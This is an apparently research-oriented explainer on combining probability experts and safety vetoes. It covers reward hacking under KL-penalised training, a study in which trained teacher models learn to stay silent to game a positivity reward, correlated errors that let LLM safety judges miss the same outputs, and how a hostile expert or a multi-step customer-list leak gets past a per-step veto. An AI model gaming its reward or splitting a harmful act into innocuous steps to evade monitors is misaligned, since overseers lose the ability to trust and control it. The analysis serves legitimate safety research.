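With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the cost falls towards zero. The table shows the cost of raising the average reward by at least about 10 for a heavy tail, T(t) = 1/t³, and a light tail, T(t) = e^(−t).

| Threshold t | Probability moved above t | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
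| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

In the last row, the heavy-tailed model behaves like the base model 99.999% of the time and otherwise produces outputs with enormous scores. If those scores are errors, its true quality is no better than the base model's. With the light tail, raising the average score by 10 requires a divergence from the base model of at least 7.6.

The product formula also fails when the reward is heavy-tailed, because Z, the base model's average of e^(r/γ), is then infinite for any value of γ. A real model has a limit on text length, so it can produce only finitely many texts and its Z is finite, but a few texts with extreme scores can make up most of Z.

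Kwa and colleagues also prove a more encouraging result. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit. Independence is essential, and it probably doesn't hold in practice. Suppose quality follows a standard bell curve, and the reward is exact except for responses within one unit of the average, where the error has a standard deviation of 2. As we select for higher rewards, most of the selected responses are near-average ones with large errors, which are at most one unit better than average.

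To see which case applied, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. The rewards for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed. A search for unusually high-scoring text found some, but the Llama model gave it such low probability that producing it 1% of the time would add about 13 units of KL divergence and raise the reward by two or three hundredths of a point.

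Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, agree that open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. To test the effect of heavy tails, they raised a small reward model's scores to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping their signs, which preserves the ranking. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on these scores and used a stronger reward model to estimate true quality. Under a KL penalty, the estimated quality rose at first and then collapsed as the model moved further from its starting point. When they trained a model to exploit a reward model's weaknesses, heavy tails appeared without any change to the scores. A reward model can therefore pass a test on ordinary outputs and still fail on the outputs that training later finds.

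### How a bounded reward limits the damage

A reward with an upper limit prevents this runaway growth. Let R be the highest possible reward and r̄ the base model's average reward. Training multiplies an output's probability by e^(r(y)/γ) / Z. The numerator is at most e^(R/γ). Z is an average of exponentials, which by Jensen's inequality is at least the exponential of the average, e^(r̄/γ). Therefore

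p(y) ≤ p₀(y) × e^((R − r̄)/γ)

The same limit applies to the total probability of any group of outputs. If R is one point above r̄ and γ is 0.1, training can multiply a probability by at most e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so a one-in-a-billion output stays below about 1 in 45,000. If R is 2.1 points above r̄, the limit exceeds a billion and offers no protection against that output, so the cap has to be low relative to γ.

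The log-sigmoid reward of Wang and colleagues has such a cap because it is the logarithm of a probability. If q is the chance that a response beats the reference response, the exponentiated reward is q^(1/γ), which never exceeds one. In their helpfulness tests, they set the reference at a level that 15% of the starting model's responses reach. Those responses have a q of at least one half, so the normalizing constant Z is at least 0.15 × 0.5^(1/γ). Training can therefore multiply a response's probability by at most about 13 when γ is 1 and about 6,800 when γ is 0.1. When γ is 0.01, the limit is too high to matter.

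The reward-shaping experiments support this remedy, since lowering the ceiling on the reward reduced reward hacking much as a larger γ did. But a cap can hide real differences. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading system, which would ignore huge gains and losses if its reward were capped. They also warn against capping only the average reward. Once the average is near its ceiling, the objective favours reducing the divergence, and a model with rare, extreme errors can do that at almost no loss.

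Another remedy replaces the KL penalty. Zhang and colleagues use the Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in an output's probability more heavily. For an order α above 1, the best result is usually

p(y) = p₀(y) × max(r(y) − t, 0)^(1/(α − 1)) / Z

where t is a threshold that depends on how much divergence the designer allows. With α at 2, an output's probability grows in proportion to r − t instead of exponentially. To catch up with an output that is a billion times as likely under the base model, it needs an r − t a billion times as large. The reward also gains a hard veto, because every output that scores below t gets exactly zero. With orders from 2 to 10, the estimated quality generally rose and levelled off instead of collapsing.

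Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) argue in *Best-of-Tails* that when the reward is reliable, this caution can make proportional weighting miss unusually good responses that exponential weighting would find. Their method moves between the two for each prompt, based on how the candidate responses' rewards are distributed.

### Acts the base model cannot rule out

A cap limits how much training multiplies the base model's probabilities, so it only helps if those probabilities are already low enough. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a careful predictor of human behaviour assigns too much probability to unusual acts. The people it imitates might never do something, but the predictor has seen only their past actions, which don't establish what they would do in a new situation.

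Their theorem concerns an idealised predictor that considers every computable hypothesis about the people it imitates and gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter programs:

1. For each hypothesis, there is another that makes the same predictions until some event happens for the first time, and then predicts a switch to maximising reward.
2. If describing the switch takes n extra bits, the second hypothesis starts with at least 2^(−n) times the weight of the first.
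3. Until the event happens, both hypotheses make the same predictions, so no amount of data can change their relative weight.
4. After the event, the predictor still gives the switch a probability of at least about 2^(−n).

If the switch takes 30 bits, its probability is about one in a billion. When γ is 0.1, a reward advantage of 2.07 offsets that low probability. More training data helps only by making simple first-time events rarer, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly.

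Imitation also controls the wrong divergence. Suppose the trusted people never do something, and the base model gives it a probability of 0.1%. The divergence from the people to the base model is only 0.001, so the imitation looks excellent. But a trained model that copies the base model exactly has an infinite divergence from the people, because it sometimes does something they never do.

Cohen and colleagues tested the argument on Mixtral, an open language model, in simulated conversations between a teacher and a student. The trained model played the teacher and got more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. They limited its total KL divergence from Mixtral to 10 or 20 per conversation. A limit of 10 still allows the trained model to always show a behaviour that Mixtral shows in about one in 22,000 conversations.

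The trained teachers learned to say nothing, often with the smaller budget and more consistently with the larger one. The student's silence counted as neutral, so it was a safe way to earn reward. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations would contain a teacher who keeps responding with silence. A language model judge preferred the untrained model's conversations to the 20-unit teacher's in 89% of comparisons.

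The experiment confirms only part of the theory. It shows that training can amplify silence, a simple behaviour that people rarely show. But silence poses little danger, and no real language model is the idealised predictor in the theorem.

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a base model that gives each act the lowest probability assigned by any hypothesis that remains plausible. These minimums can add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks a person for help. If one of the plausible hypotheses correctly describes the trusted people, an act they would never take gets zero probability, and no finite reward can raise it. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation for large models.

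### Experts that miss the same things

Combining several experts offers little protection against unsafe outputs that none of them vetoes. Suppose two safety experts each miss 10% of unsafe outputs. If their errors are independent, only 1% of unsafe outputs get past both. If the errors have a correlation of 0.56, the share rises to 0.1² + 0.56 × 0.1 × 0.9, or about 6%.

That correlation comes from Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. They asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses. Each model was right 91–93% of the time on a general test, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On a safety dataset, their average accuracy was only 71% and the correlation was 0.60. By the researchers' measure, the three models supplied about as much information as 1.4 independent judges would.

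Models from different companies still share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

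Shared errors also limit how much a geometric mean can reduce error, because it averages logarithms. If n logarithms have errors of equal variance and pairwise correlation ρ, the error of their average has ρ + (1 − ρ)/n times that variance. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports correlations between about 0.37 and 0.60 when different small models estimated quantities. At 0.60, averaging any number of models would leave at least 60% of the variance.

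A plain product can make a shared error worse. In a small test reported in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), a GPT model and several Claude models sometimes gave the same wrong answers, with average confidence of about 85% and 78%. If two experts gave these probabilities to the same wrong answer to a yes-or-no question, their plain product would give it 95%.

The safety of a veto depends mostly on how often every expert misses the same unsafe output, which correlations between pairs of experts cannot determine. Suppose three experts each miss half of all unsafe outputs, and no two have correlated errors. It may be that either none or exactly two of them miss each output, so at least one always objects. But it may also be that either exactly one or all three miss each output, in which case no expert objects to a quarter of the unsafe outputs.

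Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured this kind of joint failure. All 67 models failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), while a statistical model fitted to their pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. With so few joint failures, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

A veto still has an advantage over a majority vote when at least one expert is right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was correct on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, but at least one model was correct on 98.4%. A single dissenter with a veto could have blocked many of the majority's errors, although giving every model a veto would also let mistaken dissenters block correct answers.

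Choosing experts that fail differently helps more than adding similar ones. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of smaller open models on the general test. On the safety dataset, adding five smaller models to six leading ones raised the accuracy of a majority vote from 67% to 71%. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used data compression to measure the similarity of 38 models' writing. After correcting for chance, they found that the least similar pairs shared errors about half as often as the most similar pairs, but still more often than chance would predict.

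Most of these studies tested knowledge and reasoning, not the detection of dangerous outputs. Their results make independent errors a poor default assumption for safety experts, but they don't show how often real safety experts all miss the same danger.

### Small risks add up

In the first example with a base model and a safety expert, the plain product reduced the unsafe reply's probability to 0.03%. If a system faces that risk independently 10,000 times, the chance of at least one unsafe reply is

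1 − (1 − 0.0003)^10,000 ≈ 95%

The expected number of unsafe replies is three, whether or not the failures are independent. Only the 95% chance of at least one unsafe reply assumes independence. If failures cluster, they occur on fewer days, with more on each.

To keep the chance of at least one unsafe reply in 10,000 replies below 1%, the risk per reply has to be about 1 in a million. In the same example, the safety expert would have to lower its probability for the unsafe reply from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 3 million under the plain product, or to below 1 in a trillion under the equal-weight geometric mean, which dilutes the veto.

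An expert can easily output a very small probability, but checking it is hard. If a system shows no failures in n independent tests, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. Confirming that the risk is at most one in a million therefore takes about three million tests without a failure. People who look for inputs that defeat the safeguards can also make failures far more common than such tests suggest.

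The cap on amplification leaves the same kind of risk. With the log-sigmoid reward and γ at 0.1, the probability of a one-in-a-billion output could rise to about 7 in a million. Over 10,000 outputs, the chance of it appearing at least once would be up to 6.6%. Whether this is acceptable depends on the harm. A product that makes insults rare enough may still be far too weak to prevent an act that must never happen.

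### Harm spread over many steps

A veto can also fail because no single step looks bad enough to trigger it. The KL divergence of a whole text is the expected sum of the divergences at each token, so many small changes can add up to a large one. In Cohen and colleagues' experiment, a KL budget of 20 nats spread evenly over 256 tokens would be about 0.08 per token, which is equivalent to making each chosen token 8% more likely. Over the whole conversation, the same budget can make a behaviour certain even if its base probability was 1 in 485 million.

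Most of the trained teachers' divergence from the base model came from the first few silences. After those, the base model itself predicted more silence, so staying silent added little divergence. When Cohen and colleagues made the conversations longer but kept the total divergence budget fixed, silence was about as frequent with a budget of 10 and more frequent with a budget of 20, even though the average divergence per token had fallen.

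They recommend limiting the total divergence instead of the divergence per token, because a fixed limit per token becomes weaker as outputs get longer. At 0.01 nats per token, a text of about 2,100 tokens can diverge by 21 nats in total, which is enough to make a one-in-a-billion behaviour certain.

Besides losing vetoes when a system rescales at every token, a safety expert that scores each step separately can miss harm that comes from the steps combined. Suppose an agent copies a customer list into a new file, gives the file a harmless name, and attaches it to an email to an outside address. Each action is routine in office work, so the expert may rate it as highly as the alternatives. The expert then has no influence at any step. Multiplying its scores over the whole sequence doesn't help, because the ratio of each action's score to the alternatives' is one, and the product of those ratios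 is also one. To prevent the leak, the expert has to judge the actions together before the agent sends the email.

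## When does the veto block or distort the wrong things?

A mistaken near-zero probability has the same effect in a product as a well-founded one, so a veto strong enough to stop a dangerous output can stop a correct one too. Wrongly blocking an output also inflates the probabilities of the others, because rescaling distributes the blocked output's probability among them.

### Zeros that evidence cannot correct

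If one forecaster gives an event exactly zero, a thousand others who give it 99% can't outvote the zero.

Later evidence can't undo a zero either, because Bayes' rule also multiplies. Evidence that is a million times as likely if the event happens as if it doesn't will raise odds of one to a million to even, but it leaves odds of zero at zero. If the group then sees the event happen, Bayes' rule gives no answer, because the observation rules out every possibility to which the group gave any probability.

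Rounding, like a small sample, can produce a zero that doesn't reflect anyone's judgement. The standard 16-bit number format has no positive value below about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so a probability of one in a billion becomes zero unless the software stores its logarithm instead.

Zeros can also hide errors during training. In contrastive divergence, the one-step training method, Hinton notes that a model whose step leaves the data unchanged is sure to be perfect only if every possible step has a nonzero probability. Otherwise the model may give high probability to a region that the step can never reach from the data, and training won't find the error. To ensure that every possible data point has some probability, he recommends techniques such as weight decay, which keeps a model's parameters small.

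### Zadeh's two doctors

In an earlier example, two experts each ruled out the other's favourite, so all the probability went to an outcome that each had given only 1%. The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh made these numbers famous in 1979. He used them to criticise Dempster–Shafer theory, which lets a source give weight to a set of possibilities, such as "meningitis or concussion", without dividing it between them. AI researchers at the time saw the theory as a promising way to handle uncertainty in expert systems, as Zadeh noted in *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* (1986).

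The theory combines two sources with Dempster's rule, which multiplies their weights, drops the combinations that contradict each other, and rescales the rest. When the sources give weight only to single outcomes, this is the plain product of experts. R Project's *Zadeh Example*, a guide to software for the theory, works through the case:

| Diagnosis | Doctor A | Doctor B | Multiplied value | After rescaling |
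|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meningitis | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Brain tumour | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 100% |
| Concussion | 0 | 0.99 | 0 | 0% |

In Zadeh's example, two doctors each think a tumour very unlikely, yet the combination rule makes it certain. Zadeh blamed the rescaling. The multiplied values add up to only 0.0001 because the other 99.99% of the doctors' combined weight fell on contradictory diagnoses. Dividing by 0.0001 makes the values add up to 1, so the result shows no sign of this conflict.

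Some replies defend the answer. If doctor A has a test that excludes concussion and doctor B has one that excludes meningitis, a tumour is the only diagnosis left. The answer also looks sensible when the same numbers describe preferences. If two friends are choosing among three films and each refuses to see the other's favourite, they should see the third, even if neither likes it much.

Rolf Haenni replied in 2005 that the problem was how Zadeh had modelled the situation. The R Project's guide develops this reply. Doctor A gives concussion no weight, which suggests A never considered it, and the same goes for B and meningitis. The guide therefore assumes only that at least one of the doctors is right. "Meningitis or concussion" then gets a weight of 0.98, and a tumour alone gets 0.0001. Converting all the weights to probabilities gives 49.5% each for meningitis and concussion and 1% for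 a tumour. An equal mixture of the two doctors' opinions gives almost exactly the same figures, so this reply defends the theory by giving up the veto.

Philippe Smets, another defender of the theory, kept the multiplication but dropped the rescaling. The contradictory 99.99% then remains as a sign that the true diagnosis may not be on the list. Yet Judea Pearl's *Rejoinder to Comments on "Reasoning With Belief Functions"* quotes Smets as agreeing that using Dempster's rule blindly can be "very dangerous indeed".

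*On the Behavior of Dempster's Rule of Combination* rejects the theory altogether, objecting to the rule's "dictatorial power" and its inability to manage conflict. It recommends the PCR5 rule, which returns the weight of each contradiction to the outcomes that caused it. For Zadeh's doctors, PCR5 gives meningitis and concussion almost 50% each and a tumour 0.03%.

The result also depends on whether the zeros are exact. In the next table, each doctor gives the other's favourite diagnosis a small probability instead of zero, and lowers the probability of their own favourite by the same amount.

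| Probability given to the other doctor's diagnosis | Tumour, plain product | Tumour, equal-weight geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.000001 | 98.1% | 83.4% |
| 0.0001 | 33.6% | 33.4% |
| 0.01 | 0.5% | 4.8% |

When doctors dismiss a diagnosis, few could say whether they mean its probability is one in a hundred or one in a million. The difference hardly matters in a mixture, but in the product here it determines whether a tumour is nearly certain or nearly excluded.

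### A faulty or hostile expert

When experts can assign probabilities of exactly zero, one bad expert can make the product zero for every outcome. It can do this by putting all its probability on an outcome that another expert rules out, or, if it is a broken filter, by masking every token.

A hostile expert can also choose the output by vetoing everything else. Suppose nine honest experts each give a harmful reply a probability of one in a million and a safe reply the rest. A tenth gives the harmful reply 1 and the safe reply 0. The multiplied values are

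harmful reply: (10⁻⁶)⁹ × 1 = 10⁻⁵⁴

safe reply: (0.999999)⁹ × 0 = 0

Z is therefore 10⁻⁵⁴, and dividing by it gives the harmful reply a probability of 100%. An equal mixture would give that reply about 10%. Adding honest experts makes Z smaller but doesn't change the result. Reducing the hostile expert's weight doesn't change it either, unless the weight falls to zero. Otherwise, only an exact zero from an honest expert can stop the harmful reply, and then the system has no output. A tiny Z is a sign that something is wrong, so a system could refuse to answer when Z is too small.

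An expert that uses softmax can't assign exact zeros, so it has to outweigh the other nine. To make the harmful reply as likely as the safe one, it must favour the harmful reply by a factor of 10⁵⁴, which takes a difference of about 124 between the two logits. That difference is far larger than in normal use, but softmax doesn't limit it.

The same thing can happen without hostile intent. Suppose a toxicity classifier trained only on English gives near-zero ratings to all French words and normal ratings to English ones. In a French conversation, the product would favour English words, even if the base model gave them very low probability and the French reply was harmless.

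### When the worst score dominates

Scores that vary continuously can cause a milder distortion without any exact zeros. If G is the geometric mean of scores s₁ to sₙ, its derivative is

∂G/∂sᵢ = wᵢ × G / sᵢ

The derivative of the geometric mean G with respect to a score sᵢ has sᵢ in its denominator, so when the weights are equal, G is most sensitive to the lowest score. For two equally weighted scores of 0.01 and 0.81, the derivatives are 4.5 and 0.056, so a small change in the lower score affects G 81 times as much. Raising the lower score from 0.01 to 0.02 increases G from 0.09 to 0.127, while raising the higher score to 1 increases G only to 0.1.

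The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) ranks countries by the Human Development Index (HDI), which combines scores for life expectancy, education and income. The HDI gained the veto property in 2010, when UNDP replaced the arithmetic mean of these scores with a geometric mean so that a high score in one area could no longer fully make up for a low score in another.

UNDP still uses the geometric mean, according to its *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes*. Each score runs from 0 at a chosen minimum to 1 at a chosen maximum. The minimums, which UNDP calls "natural zeros", are a life expectancy of 20 years, no schooling, and an income of $100 per person. They serve the same purpose as the baselines in a Nash product. Income enters as a logarithm because an extra dollar helps people less when they already have a lot of money.

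An index like this implies a price for a year of life, namely the extra income that would make up for losing one year of life expectancy. With income Y and life expectancy L, the derivatives give, for small changes,

geometric mean: Y × ln(Y / 100) / (L − 20)

arithmetic mean: Y × ln(750) / 65

The table applies the formulas to Benin's 2023 figures and to an imaginary country with the same life expectancy, 60.8 years, but an income just above the minimum.

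| Income per person | Price of a year of life, arithmetic mean | Price of a year of life, geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| $3,806 (Benin) | $388 | $339 |
| $110 | $11 | $0.26 |

The two rules give nearly the same result for Benin. When income is near the minimum, the geometric mean gives an extra year of life almost no value relative to income, because even a small change in income has an enormous effect on the index.

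Martin Ravallion, then an economist at the World Bank, objected in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* that the new formula greatly reduced the weight of longevity in poor countries, which most users probably wouldn't realise. In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (2011), he calculated that the implied value of an extra year of life expectancy was $0.51 in Zimbabwe, then the poorest country in the index, and about $9,000 in the richest. A policy that raised Zimbabwe's income by $0.52 per person and cut life expectancy by a year would therefore have raised its score.

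Zimbabwe also had the lowest HDI, 0.14, and the next country had 0.24. Ravallion calculated in *How can Zimbabwe avoid having the world's worst Human Development Index?* that to match that country through life expectancy alone, Zimbabwe would have needed 154 years instead of 47. Through schooling alone, it would have needed 41 years per person instead of about 8. Through income alone, $240 per person would have been enough.

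Francisco Rodríguez, the head of research at UNDP's Human Development Report Office, defended the change in *What the New HDI tells us about Africa*. He wrote that the new formula was meant to put the most emphasis on a country's worst dimension, since a country that has just suffered an HIV epidemic should emphasize health more than before. He added that the HDI measures people's capabilities, meaning their opportunities to lead lives they value, rather than their welfare. A year of life appears to be worth a lot of income in rich countries because extra income adds so little to capabilities there.

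Logging income explains only part of the gap between Ravallion's highest and lowest prices. The highest is over 17,000 times the lowest, while the richest country's income is 460 times the poorest's. With logged income, an arithmetic mean makes the price proportional to income, so it would also give a ratio of 460. The remaining factor of about 37 comes from multiplying the scores. The HIV example also doesn't fit Zimbabwe, which had the fourth-lowest life expectancy in the world. Its health got little weight because its income was even closer to the minimum than its life expectancy was.

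Ravallion found that the geometric mean, rather than the new minimums and maximums, had caused the drop in the price, though he thought the minimum for income was arguably too high. Sources also disagree about the new formula's overall effect. Rodríguez reported that it lowered sub-Saharan Africa's HDI only from 64.1% to 62.3% of the world average. *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010), from New York University's Development Research Institute, replied that with the data held constant, the scores of countries with low HDIs fell considerably.

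UNDP cites Sudhir Anand's work with Amartya Sen for its treatment of income, and Anand called Ravallion's criticism "compelling" in *Recasting Human Development Measures* (2018). *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution* finds that Ravallion's proposed replacement has more sensible trade-offs than the HDI but less sensible country rankings.

### Rewards of zero everywhere

Multiplied scores can also leave a system that learns by trial and error with nothing to learn from, as when every response in a GRPO group gets zero. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026) describes a ByteDance shopping system that chooses and orders the products, videos and advertisements a user sees. Its training uses the same kind of comparison, with 32 lists for each request:

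advantage = (reward − group average) / √(group variance + 10⁻⁸)

If all 32 rewards are equal, every advantage is zero.

When pass-or-fail scores are multiplied, the chance that every attempt in a group scores zero rises quickly as requirements are added. Suppose a system meets each requirement half the time, independently of the others. With five requirements, one attempt in 32 meets them all on average, and 36% of groups of 32 attempts contain no such attempt. With ten requirements, 97% of groups that size contain none. A sum would still distinguish an attempt that met nine requirements from one that met none.

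Continuous scores don't fully solve this. If exactly one score is zero, raising it raises the product. If two are zero, raising either one alone leaves the product at zero, so the learner gets no signal that it has improved.

### What a floor repairs and what it costs

Setting a minimum value f that every expert must assign reduces each of these problems. A mistaken veto then leaves a nonzero value that later evidence can raise, and failed attempts that differ in quality can get different rewards. In Zadeh's example, a floor of 0.01 gives the tumour a probability of 0.5% under the product (last row of the table).

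Hinton's early experiments already put a floor under the density an expert could give a point. In his toy problem with 24 clusters of points, each expert was a mixture of a bell curve (a Gaussian) and a uniform distribution, which gives every point the same density. A point far from an expert's bell curve therefore still gets the uniform part's density. In another experiment, he trained 40 of these experts on small images that each contained one edge. For any given image, only about half of the experts had a high probability of using their bell curves, and the others had little influence.

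The uniform part changes what happens when experts contradict each other. Suppose two experts predict a number between −50 and 50, and each spreads 10% of its probability evenly over that range. The first expert puts the rest in a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the second puts it in a bell curve centred on 10 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Without the uniform parts, the product would be a single narrow peak at 9.9, as in the earlier example of overconfidence. With them, the product is close to an average of the two experts, with about 47% of the probability in each expert's curve and 5% spread evenly. If both curves were centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, over 99% of the probability would still come from multiplying the two curves.

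In the toy problem, Hinton made an exception for one expert, which always had to use its bell curve, presumably because otherwise all the experts might use their uniform parts at once and leave no bell curve to sample from. That expert had no floor, so nothing limited its veto.

A floor of f keeps an expert's probabilities between f and 1, so by the odds formula the expert can change the odds between two outcomes by a factor of at most (1/f)^w, where w is its weight. The drawback is that this limit is the same whether the expert is right, mistaken or hostile. The table shows a plain product with two possible replies, one harmful and one safe. In the middle column, a hostile expert promotes a harmful reply that the other experts jointly give a probability of one in a million. In the last column, a safety expert opposes a harmful reply that the others jointly make 1,000 times as likely as the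 safe one.

| Floor | Harmful reply, promoted by a hostile expert | Harmful reply, opposed by a safety expert |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 99% | 0.001% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 50% | 0.1% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 1% | 9% |
| 10⁻² | 0.01% | 91% |

Any floor high enough to contain the hostile expert also weakens the safety expert. No setting in the table keeps both figures below 1%.

Floors also add up when there are many outcomes. If a safety expert spreads 1% of its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens, each gets at least 2 × 10⁻⁷. If 1,000 of those tokens are unacceptable at some point in a text, the expert gives them at least 0.02% in total.

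The choice of floor can also largely determine the result. UNDP measures inequality in schooling as 1 − g/μ, where g is the geometric mean of people's years of schooling and μ is the arithmetic mean. A single person with no schooling would make g zero and the measured inequality 1, the maximum, so UNDP adds one year to everyone's figure. For two people with 0 and 8 years, inequality is then 0.40. Adding a tenth of a year instead would make it 0.78.

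*OneTrans-GSR* uses a floor of 0.0001 in its reward, a weighted geometric mean of scores for clicks, orders, sales value and repeat purchases. It rescales each score within the group of 32 lists, so that the best list gets about 1 and the worst gets 0. Without the floor, the worst list on any objective would get a reward of zero, even if it was only slightly worse than the rest. ByteDance doesn't state the weights. If they were equal, the floor would contribute a factor of 0.0001^(1/4) = 0.1, so a list that came last on one objective and first on the other three would get a reward of 0.1. This tenfold penalty is enough to discourage neglecting an objective but far too weak to rule it out.

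The weakened veto may still have helped balance the objectives. The reward models' scores were 8% higher for clicks, 31% higher for orders and 29% higher for sales value than they were for lists from ByteDance's existing system. A method that standardises the objectives separately and adds them had a larger gain for clicks (15%) but smaller gains for orders (25%) and sales value (11%). The sales value results varied widely from day to day, and they are the reward models' estimates rather than actual sales.

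ByteDance's system enforces the rules that a list must never break by masking forbidden items as it builds the list, rather than through the reward. This is a hard veto. The system reserves the floor for objectives that it can trade against each other. The masks still have the weaknesses of exact zeros. The system checks each rule separately, so a half-finished list can pass every check even when no way of completing it would satisfy all the rules.

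## Can a combination rule keep the veto and tolerate faulty experts?

A floor weakens every expert's veto by the same amount, whether the expert is right or wrong. Other remedies leave the experts' values unchanged and either change the combination rule or let the system return nothing when the experts disagree.

### From the minimum to the maximum

The geometric mean and the mixture both belong to a family of rules, the generalised means. With weights that sum to one and a chosen power τ, the rule is

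p(x) = (w₁ × p₁(x)^τ + … + wₙ × pₙ(x)^τ)^(1/τ) / Z

The formula gives the mixture when the power τ is 1 and the harmonic mean when τ is −1. As τ approaches zero, it approaches the geometric mean. In the limit, it gives each outcome the lowest value that any expert assigns as τ goes to −∞, or the highest as τ goes to +∞, and then rescales.

The table applies five members of the family to two cases. In the first, the earlier example, a base model assigns an unsafe reply a probability of 0.6 and a safety expert assigns it 0.0001. In the second, one of ten equally weighted experts assigns an outcome a probability of 0.0001 and the other nine assign it 0.5.

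| Rule | Power τ | Does one zero decide? | Unsafe reply, two experts | Value before rescaling, ten experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | −∞ | yes | 0.025% | 0.0001 |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | yes | 0.037% | 0.001 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | yes | 1.25% | 0.21 |
| Mixture | 1 | no | 30.0% | 0.45 |
| Maximum | +∞ | no | 37.5% | 0.5 |

If any expert assigns a probability of zero, the combined result is zero whenever the power τ is zero or below. With a negative power, p^τ grows without limit as p approaches zero, so one zero makes the sum infinite, and raising that sum to the negative power 1/τ gives zero. With a positive power, 0^τ is zero, so only the other experts' terms contribute to the sum. Chan and colleagues describe the rules with a power of zero or below as seeking consensus, and the others as seeking coverage.

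The boundary is sharp only for exact zeros. With two equally weighted experts and a power of 0.1, a zero from one expert reduces the outcome to 1/1,024 of the other expert's value, which is a strong soft veto.

Negative powers also prevent the dilution that weakens a geometric mean. If one expert's value v is far below all the others, the harmonic mean is about v/w, where w is that expert's weight, while the geometric mean shrinks only in proportion to v^w. With ten equally weighted experts, the harmonic mean stays within a factor of ten of the lowest value. But moving towards the minimum gives more influence to a faulty expert's mistaken near-zero value as well as to a good safety expert's justified one.

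### What the overlap guarantees

The minimum has a simpler bound on risk than the geometric mean. Its normaliser is the overlap, which is found by taking the smallest probability any expert assigns to each outcome and summing over all outcomes. For two experts, the overlap equals one minus the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities.

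For any unsafe output, the smallest probability is no higher than the safest expert's. Adding up over all unsafe outputs, the minimum's total before rescaling can't exceed the safest expert's risk. Dividing by the overlap gives

risk ≤ (risk of the safest expert) / overlap

The limit on risk for the geometric mean includes every expert's risk, so a risky base model raises it. The limit here depends only on the safest expert's risk and the overlap, and it holds even if nobody knows which expert is safest. If the safest expert has a risk of 0.01% and the overlap is 0.5, the combined risk is at most 0.02%, however dangerous the other experts are.

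Dividing by the overlap is still a weakness. In the earlier pair of examples with one unsafe and two safe replies, the risk is 0.011% with the minimum and 0.33% with the geometric mean when the experts agree about the safe replies. When they disagree, the overlap is only 0.000102, and the risk rises to 98% with the minimum and 62% with the geometric mean.

### Keeping memorised text out

Generative models sometimes memorise and reproduce works from their training data. In *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) use the minimum to guard against this. They split the data into two halves, with each copyrighted work in only one, and train a separate model on each half. For any given work, one of the two models was not trained on it, so the combination should reproduce the work only if that model might have produced it by chance.

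Their definition makes this precise. Let C be a copyrighted work and safe(C) a model trained without access to it. A model p is k-near access-free if, for every work C, every prompt and every output y,

log₂(p(y) / safe(C)(y)) ≤ k

So p is at most 2^k times as likely as the safe model to produce anything resembling C. If the safe model would write a passage by chance with probability 2⁻²⁰⁰ and k is 20, p writes it with probability at most 2⁻¹⁸⁰.

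For the minimum of the two models, Vyas and colleagues prove that k is at most −log₂(overlap). This is the earlier limit on risk, with "resembles C" in place of "unsafe". For the geometric mean, they bound the KL divergence from the combination to the safe model by −2 × log₂ Z. This guarantee is weaker because KL divergence is the average log ratio over outputs, and a few outputs can have log ratios far above the average. To limit the chance of copying, they have to assume that the log ratio is rarely far from its average.

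In one of their examples, each model outputs its own memorised text half the time and otherwise draws from a distribution that both models share. If each model gives the other's text zero probability, both the minimum and the geometric mean return exactly the shared distribution, so the combined model never outputs either memorised text.

The minimum and the geometric mean differ when probabilities are very small but not zero. Suppose each model assigns the other's text a probability of one in a billion. The minimum then produces each text about once in 500 million outputs, and the geometric mean about once in 22,000.

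The method extends to works that appear in more than one item. If a work appears in at most m items, splitting the data into m + 1 parts ensures that at least one model was trained without it.

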